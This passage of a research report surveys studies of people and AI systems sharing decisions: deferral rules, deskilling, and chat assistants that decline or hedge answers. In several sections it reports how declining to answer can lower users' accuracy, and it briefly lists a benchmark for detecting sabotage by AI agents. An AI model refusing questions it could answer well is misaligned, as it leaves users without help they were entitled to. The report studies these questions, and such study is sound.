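| Mid performers (33) | 68% | 74% | 23% | 60% |
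| High performers (9) | 88% | 88% | 9% | 80% |

When an AI is right 75% of the time, a player does better by checking its answers than by copying them only if the player is more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. This ratio was 1.6 for low performers, 2.6 for mid performers and nearly 9 for high performers. Low performers gained the most from the AI, but would have gained even more by copying every answer.

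Sorting people by a test score and then measuring them again can create false gains, because some of the lowest scorers were unlucky on the first test. This explains little here, since the low performers scored 51% on the sorting test and had scored a similar 53% in an earlier practice round. The high performers scored 88% on the sorting test but 83% in the practice round, so the 88% may slightly overstate their skill and hide a small benefit from the AI.

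Deferral might have suited the weaker players better than advice. If the AI's confidence had been calibrated and spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the formulas at the start of this section would give deferral rates of 2%, 36% and 76% for the three groups, and joint accuracies of 75%, 78% and 89%. Those accuracies are 8, 4 and 1 percentage points higher than the players achieved with advice. The comparison is rough because the simulated AI had no confidence scores and players' accuracy would vary from clip to clip.

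Inkpen and colleagues also tested three versions of the AI that were all 75% accurate but made different mistakes. Players working alone recognised 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones. One version caught 95% of stalls but also raised many false alarms. With it, mid performers' accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, compared with about 4 points with each of the other two versions. Only eight mid performers used that version, and across all players the three versions did not differ significantly.

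Tuning of this kind can help a deferral system choose its cases. The stall-catching AI was right 11 times out of 12 when it said "flowing" but only 19 times out of 28 when it said "stalled", so a designer could automate the first answer and send the second to a person. Whether this improves accuracy depends on the person's skill. If players' errors were unrelated to the AI's, an average player would be right on about 65% of the clips the AI labelled "stalled", slightly below the AI's 68%, so only better-than-average players should receive them.

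Baseline accuracy did not predict the benefit of AI among the radiologists described earlier. However, they were all professionals, while the game's players ranged in accuracy from near chance to 88%.

### Whether the most accurate AI is the best partner

People can also decide for themselves which of the AI's answers to use. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving a case takes effort worth λ. A person with accuracy *a* should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

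*a* − λ / (1 + β)

If the person's effort is ignored, the AI should defer whenever the person is more likely to be right. Counting effort lowers the confidence cut-off for deferring. In the model with evenly spread confidence, suppose the person is right 90% of the time, the weight on effort (λ) is 0.5 and the penalty for mistakes (β) is 1. The person should then solve only cases where the AI's confidence is below 0.65. This reduces the person's share of cases from 80% to 30% and joint accuracy from 91% to about 85%. Effort matters less when mistakes are more serious. If β is 9, the cut-off rises to 0.85 and joint accuracy to nearly 91%.

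A person who follows this rule never uses the AI's uncertain answers, so the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't help the team. Bansal and colleagues proposed training the AI to maximize the team's payoff, giving up accuracy on cases the person will solve anyway to gain accuracy on the rest. On a data set they built to illustrate the idea, training a simple model this way lowered its own accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the team's average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654.

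On real data, training for the team lowered the payoff from actual decisions in all eight tests. The tests covered two kinds of model on four data sets about loans, reoffending and hospital deaths. Training for the team usually raised a second measure, expected payoff, which gives the AI credit according to the probability it assigned to the right answer.

On one of the loan data sets, retraining the model raised the team's expected payoff but lowered its actual payoff from 0.575 to 0.5. The retrained model had low confidence in every case, so the person had to solve them all. A payoff of 0.5 is what a person would get by solving every case perfectly, after deducting the effort each time. Bansal and colleagues also report that retraining helps more when the person is less accurate, but they measured this only by expected payoff, and they modelled the people in every test.

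The 2026 simulation by Amin, Yin and Khanna supports their claim better, because the single model trained for the human-AI pair's accuracy did worse alone than the standard model but made the pair more accurate.

### When cases have to wait

Skilled people are often in short supply. In the evenly spread model, a person who is 90% accurate should ideally decide 80% of cases, but may have time for only 20%. The designer should then hand over the 20% where the AI is least confident, which gives a team accuracy of 82%. The cut-off of 0.6 that was a mistake earlier in the section gives the same result, and is the best available here. Those first 20% of cases add 7 points to the AI's accuracy, while the next 60% would add only 9 more.

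Fixed limits of this kind work badly when the workload varies. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies platforms where an AI decides whether to keep or remove each post and can send some to human reviewers. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer. A reviewer who handled 10,000 a month would see 0.25% of them. Harmful posts also do their harm early, so a correct decision prevents less harm when it comes late.

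Each deferral therefore makes other posts wait longer, which ordinary learning to defer doesn't take into account. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, the AI estimates the harm its best guess would cause over a post's lifetime and compares this with the number of similar posts already in the queue. Suppose the expected harm is 0.3 an hour, the post will attract viewers for 20 hours, and the rule gives harm and queue length equal weight. The total expected harm is 6, so the AI defers the post if fewer than six similar ones are waiting. The best deferral rate falls when the queue is long and rises when reviewers are idle.

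This rule treats harm and uncertainty separately. Reviewing a type of post that is harmful half the time, but only trivially, gains little. Review may be more useful for a type that is usually fine but occasionally very harmful, even though the AI is surer of its answer there. A designer who counts only right and wrong decisions would instead prioritize the trivially harmful type.

The researchers proved a limit on how much worse their rule can be than an ideal plan with the same number of reviewers. The limit grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays in view. If that time quadruples, the limit doubles, but the loss from leaving everything to the AI, or sending everything to people, can quadruple. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right. If they sometimes made mistakes, each review would prevent less harm, so the AI should stop deferring when the queue is shorter.

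Deferring too little can also do harm later, because the AI learns the true answer only for posts that people review. If the deferral rule is based only on immediate harm, the AI can end up learning nothing about whole types of post. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for posts whose labels would improve the AI most. It holds one post at a time, and reviewers give it priority.

### Whether skill changes with use

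All of these methods measure the person's skill, but working with AI may change it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change among 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI.

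The 6-point fall has a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study compared two periods rather than randomising exposure to AI, so a change in the patients or in how busy the centres were could account for some of the fall. The detection rate is also an indirect measure of skill, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed.

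The doctors had used the AI as an adviser, and deferral could affect skill differently. A person who receives only deferred cases must judge them without the AI's answer, which may keep their judgment in practice, but they stop seeing the easy cases from which they would learn what normal looks like. Bondi's and Jabbour's experiments on deferral messages each took place in a single session, so they could not detect slow gains or losses in skill. Earlier experience with decision-support tools may also help, as it seemed to among Jabbour's clinicians.

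Under these formulas, if the person's accuracy falls from 70% to 64% and the cut-off stays at 0.70, joint accuracy falls from 79% to 76.6%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.64 recovers only 0.4 percentage points, so most of the loss comes from the person's lower skill rather than the outdated cut-off. The adjustment also reduces the person's share of cases from 40% to 28%. If skill depends on practice, handling fewer cases could reduce it further.

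A designer can guard against this by sending people some cases that the AI would normally keep. In the 70% example, the AI is right on 85% of those cases. Giving the person a random sample of them, equal to 3% of all cases, would lower joint accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If the correct answers later became known, the designer could check whether the person's skill on ordinary cases was declining.

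## Language-model assistants that decline to answer

When a chat assistant declines a question, the question goes back to the user, who often asked because they did not know the answer. A radiologist may well read a deferred mammogram better than the AI would, but a user who asks whether two medicines interact usually can't answer better than the assistant would. In this report's terms, the assistant has abstained, and the abstention becomes a deferral only if the user then decides the question.

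Most questions to a chat assistant are also open-ended. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, but someone who guesses a name or a date is nearly always wrong. Open-ended questions also make the assistant's confidence harder to measure, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by drawing 20 answers to each question from a language model, grouping those that meant the same thing and taking the largest group as the model's answer. They tried measuring confidence by how widely the answers were spread across groups and by the confidence the model stated. They chose stated confidence because it predicted right answers with a smaller squared error.

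An assistant can also hedge by giving an answer while warning that it may be wrong. Users then get information they would not have if the assistant declined, but this helps only if they trust the answer about as much as it deserves.

### When declining serves the user better

Suppose one assistant answers every question and is right on a share *a* of them. A second assistant answers only a share *c* of the questions and is right on a share *q* of those. If users accept every answer they receive, and are right on a share *u* of the questions the second assistant declines, joint accuracy is *a* with the first assistant and *cq* + (1 − *c*)*u* with the second. The second serves users better when

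*u* > (*a* − *cq*) / (1 − *c*)

If *a* = 0.60, *c* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.85, the first assistant gets 60 of 100 questions right. The second answers 60 and gets 51 right, so to match the first, the user must correctly answer 9 of the other 40, or 22.5%. If each question had four options, a user who guessed would get 25% right on average. On open questions, a user who had no idea of the answer and couldn't look it up would fall well short of 22.5%.

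If both assistants run on the same model and give the same answers to the 60 questions, the break-even figure is the model's own accuracy on the 40 it declines. The formula is then the same as the earlier rule, which hands a case over when the person is more likely to be right. If the assistants run on different models, the break-even figure can be quite different. Against an always-answering assistant that was right on 75% of questions, the user would need to get 60% of the declined ones right. Against one that was right on only 50%, the user and the assistant that declines would be more accurate together even if the user got none of the declined questions right.

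The formula assumes that users accept every answer. This was roughly true in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), where people answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Their accuracy was 51% with a model that scored 52%, and 45% with one that scored 47%. Where users do check answers, *a* and *q* should be the accuracies of their final decisions. If users of the always-answering assistant corrected some of its mistakes and got 14 of the 40 contested questions right instead of 9, the break-even would rise from 22.5% to 35%.

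Joint accuracy also counts an unanswered question the same as a wrong answer. In the example, a user who left all 40 declined questions unanswered would have 51 right answers and 9 wrong ones, compared with 60 right and 40 wrong from the other assistant. This user loses 9 right answers but avoids 31 wrong ones. That leaves the user better off if a wrong answer does more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a right one does good.

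Xu and colleagues published enough figures for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to repeat the calculation with real data. The model answered all 952 test questions and got 68.9% right. It got 37.7% right on 122 questions drawn from those where it was least confident, which implies 73.5% on the other 830. A version that declined the 122 would therefore answer a share *c* = 0.87 of the questions with accuracy *q* = 0.735, and people would have to get 37.7% of the declined questions right for joint accuracy to break even. People without help scored 28.4% on those questions, so declining them would have lowered joint accuracy from 68.9% to about 67.7%.

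The people in that study were paid to answer other people's questions, and someone with relevant expertise might easily have exceeded 37.7%. The user's skill matters as much here as it did for the best deferral rate. Better models tend to raise the break-even, for the same reason that GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer statements worth handing to fact-checkers than GPT-4o did.

### Combining people with a language model on nine data sets

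Xu and colleagues tested whether complementarity is achievable on varied, realistic tasks. They took 1,886 questions from nine existing data sets and collected three to five answers to each from more than 420 people recruited online. The table compares the majority vote among those answers with GPT-5-mini.

| Data set | Type of question | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Facts to look up | 69.4% | 86.7% |
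| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Mixed reasoning tasks | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Detecting deception | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Detecting sabotage by AI agents | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Detecting deception | 73.3% | 81.7% |
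| All eight | | 49.9% | 68.9% |

(The researchers left the ninth data set, SimpleQA Verified, out of the combined tests because the model was already right on 98.3% of it.)

They then tried several rules for choosing between the two answers. The simplest was to use the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a cut-off. Others also required the person to be confident, or to be more confident than the model. The researchers set the cut-offs on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The best rule scored 69.3%, which was 0.4 points higher than the model alone, or about four questions out of 952. By their own estimate, a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

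The gain was small partly because people could correct few of the model's errors. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of all questions, so even always choosing the better of the two answers would have produced an accuracy of about 78%. People answered fewer than three in ten of the questions the model got wrong correctly, compared with half of all questions.

The other obstacle was identifying which questions to pass to people. The model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers, and the various rules left between 93% and 99% of questions with the model. On the deception tasks, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. These tasks include Hidden Agenda, the only data set where people scored higher than the model, so confidence was uninformative where human help was most promising. People there tended to notice social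 manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. A rule based on the content of the question might exploit that difference, but the researchers did not test one.

They also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. In one arrangement, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised human accuracy on the 122 questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, which is less than one question better than the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People mostly gained by adopting right answers, and they tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

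The other arrangement had the model divide each question into about nine smaller ones, send people those it had low confidence in, and then assemble a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the long-text questions, but people received only 0.5% of the smaller questions for that task, so most of the improvement must have come from the model's work. Accuracy fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond and did not change on the deception tasks. The model had divided the conversations in the deception tasks by topic, such as gardening advice, and none of its smaller questions addressed whether anyone was being deceptive. All of these changes rest on very few questions, with GPQA Diamond contributing about 15 to the low-confidence set before the researchers put some aside for fitting.

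Shi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tried to stop people favouring the first suggestion by showing three candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. Groups of three people who saw these answers were right on only 20.6% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. On questions the model got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. On one set of deception questions, when the model's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time.

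At those rates, showing the candidates improves accuracy only if the model is right on more than about 69% of the questions. Bondi's wildlife experiment gave a similar figure, 63%. An assistant is usually less accurate than that on the questions it would decline, which favours showing no candidates. In the GPT-5-mini result, however, people gained from suggestions that were right only 37.7% of the time. This may be because the questions were so hard that people would have answered few of them correctly on their own. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparison between helped and unhelped groups does not establish what caused the difference.

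### Trivia teams with AI members

Experienced trivia players benefited far more from AI teammates. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 players formed nine teams across two tournaments and drafted partners from 16 AI agents. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and teams knew them only by nicknames. Over 24 games, the teams decided 387 times whether to let an AI answer alone and 1,440 times whether to adopt its suggestion.

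The first kind of decision came in "tossup" questions, where a moderator reads out clues that get easier and any player, human or AI, can buzz in at any point. A right answer earns 10 points. A wrong one can cost 5 and bars the whole team from that question, so it pays to stay silent when unsure. The AI agents were worse at this than the humans, getting 29.4% of their buzzes wrong compared with 20.0%. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, and one did so after its agent took an early clue about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat to mean Willy Wonka. (The answer was Christ.)

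Muting earned points for eight of the nine teams and achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect muting. But teams muted an agent later than they should have in 73% of cases and at the best moment in only 9%. Users of a chat assistant that answers too readily would likewise have to learn from its mistakes when to stop listening to it.

In the second part of each round, the humans agreed on an answer. They then saw suggestions, confidence scores and explanations from two AI agents before giving a final answer.

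| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| Humans' first answer | 42.6% |
| One of the two AI agents, chosen at random | 59.2% |
| The two AI agents, if someone always picked a right answer when there was one | 77.5% |
| At least one human or AI answer right at the start | 80.5% |
| Team's final answer | 81.4% |

Teams that started with a wrong answer or none adopted an AI's right answer, when there was one, 94.4% of the time. They kept 98.0% of their own right answers. In about half of all cases, teams had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, much like someone who turns to a chat assistant. They then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and that answer was right in 73.4% of those cases.

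The teams' worst failures came when the humans were wrong and one AI agent confirmed their answer. In those cases, they failed to adopt the other agent's right answer about 60% of the time. The confidence scores helped little, and decisions based on them were right only 52.3% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped more, making teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

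Gor and colleagues found that teams ended with the right answer on 81.4% of questions, although at least one human or AI agent had it at first on only 80.5%. They report that teams found the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the humans nor the AI agents had it at first. This wording is ambiguous, but the totals fit only if it means 5.5% of all questions, because teams also lost around 4 or 5 points by choosing badly. On that reading, teams solved more than a quarter of the questions that everyone had initially got wrong. No rule for choosing between a human answer and an AI answer could have solved these, because both were wrong. People had to use part of an AI's explanation to reach a new answer.

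Several features of the tournament favoured teamwork. The question writers looked for questions on which people and AI systems have different weaknesses, whereas Xu's questions came from existing tests. The players were experts who could discuss each answer, and they improved over the rounds as they learned which agents to trust. A single user with an unfamiliar question has none of these advantages.

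### Handing over a case with reasons

An assistant that declines to decide a case can still pass on what it has worked out. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) presents a "guided deferral system", in which a language model reads medical reports, classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a person with a short note. The main task was to identify from reports of spinal scans which of three kinds of narrowing were present at each of six levels of the lower spine.

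For each decision, the model writes the best reason to think the condition is present, the best reason to think it isn't, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, the report described a narrowed opening that was pressing on a nerve but never named the condition. The model cited both facts and put the probability at 60%.

The system gets a second probability from a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity while the model writes. The system can average the two probabilities for the diagnosis and use either one to choose which cases to defer. It defers those where the chosen probability is closest to 0.5, as with the confidence cut-offs described earlier.

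The written probability was much less reliable than the one from the internal activity. Its calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and how often the condition was present, was 0.27, compared with 0.01 for the internal one. Because about 95% of the answers were "absent", this measure mainly reflects the easy negatives. Strong and colleagues therefore proposed a version that gives more weight to the rarer probabilities, which gave errors of 0.23 and 0.08. An assistant that uses a written percentage to decide when to decline may be using the less reliable of two available signals.

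The researchers tested the notes on 20 people with biomedical backgrounds who were not spinal specialists. Each judged the 30 cases on which the system was least certain, about 5% of the test set. Participants who disagreed with the model saw its note and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate, and on average they were more accurate with the notes than either they or the model were alone. They were also more likely to switch when the model was right than when it was wrong.

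The reasons in the notes may not explain all of the improvement. Participants saw a note only when they disagreed with the model, so they could infer from it that the model had reached the opposite conclusion. No group learned of the disagreement without reading the reasons, so the two effects can't be separated. The result differs from the wildlife experiment, where showing the AI's prediction on deferred cases lowered accuracy. Strong's participants had to commit to an answer first and then saw arguments for both sides, and either feature could have kept them from following the model's mistakes.

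### How users read an assistant's confidence

Hedging works only if users can tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 people and three models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to the answer. Participants never saw that probability.

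Researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people's estimates scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The models contained information needed to judge the answers that their text did not convey.

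Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, as intended. The researchers then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, to simulate an assistant that expresses its uncertainty accurately. For those responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

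However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. When people rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A user who learns that an answer is doubtful can switch to the other answer on a yes-or-no question, but still has three options to choose from on a four-option question and almost any answer on an open one. The benefit of an honest hedge, like that of a refusal, is therefore limited by what the user knows or can find out.

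Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did find an improvement in accuracy in an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and were more accurate. This was early evidence that a few words can reduce over-reliance, though any gain in accuracy must depend on how often the hedged answers are wrong.

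Hedging can also make people rely on an answer too little. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. The published shares are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, but the differences are too large to be explained by the small sample.

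If users ignore 96% of answers marked "I'm not sure", hedging has almost the same effect as declining to answer. On GPT-5-mini's 122 uncertain questions, people who followed the model 4% of the time and otherwise relied on themselves would score about 28.8%. With "I'm fairly sure", they would follow it 68% of the time and score 34.7%, but that wording would be misleading for answers that are right only 37.7% of the time. A message such as "this is probably wrong, but use it if you have nothing better" would be more accurate, but an experiment is needed to find out whether users would act on it.

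### AI answers and people's willingness to say "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, but having an AI answer available makes them much less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, the language model they used, almost always got wrong.

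The table shows the last two experiments. In one, people could ask for the AI's answer, and in the other it appeared automatically. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer.

| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
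| AI on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so it must have replaced some right answers they would have reached alone. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if a person is more than 50% sure. With money at stake, people answered wrongly 76% of the time and lost an average of 6 cents per question when they could ask the AI for help, compared with 32% and half a cent without it. In an earlier experiment without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

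Having money at stake made people with access to the AI consult it less often and answer more accurately. The researchers predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer, but they found no sign of this in the three experiments that tested it. People with the AI declined somewhat more often when mistakes were costly, but still far less often than people without it.

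These questions fall on the other side of the break-even point from GPT-5-mini's. The AI was almost never right, so people would have done better with an assistant that declined all six, as long as they could answer a few themselves. If they had then performed like the participants without AI, they would have answered about 27% correctly instead of 7% to 16%. But Step 3.5 Flash gave fluent wrong answers instead of declining, and an assistant can withhold such answers only if its confidence helps distinguish them from correct ones.

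The design isolates the effect of bad advice, so it provides little evidence about a typical session with a current assistant. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. A user who stops saying "I don't know" may be acting sensibly when most of the assistant's answers are right.

### Results from language models and results from classifiers

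None of the experiments in this section had people bring their own questions to a chat assistant that declined some of them. The closest are Strong's pilot, in which a language model handed cases over to people, and the trivia tournaments, in which AI agents could stay silent. Xu, Steyvers and Marcoccia each tested real people with real language-model output, but their models answered every question. Estimates of the effect of declining that are based on their figures assume that people would do as well after a refusal as people who had no AI answer to begin with.

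Evidence on how people react when they learn that an AI has withheld an answer comes from Bondi's wildlife classifier and from the diagnostic predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed to clinicians. The wildlife result may not apply well to language-model assistants, because those participants could look harder at the photograph, while concentrating doesn't help a user who never learned a fact. A refusal might prompt that user to search elsewhere, but this would help only if they found a reliable source.

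The clinicians overlooked conditions on which the AI had deferred. This mistake seems more likely to recur with chat assistants, because they also often answer several questions at once. If a user asks about the risks of combining three medicines and the assistant discusses two in detail but doesn't mention the third, the user may assume the third is safe. An assistant that declines part of a question should therefore say which part it has left out.
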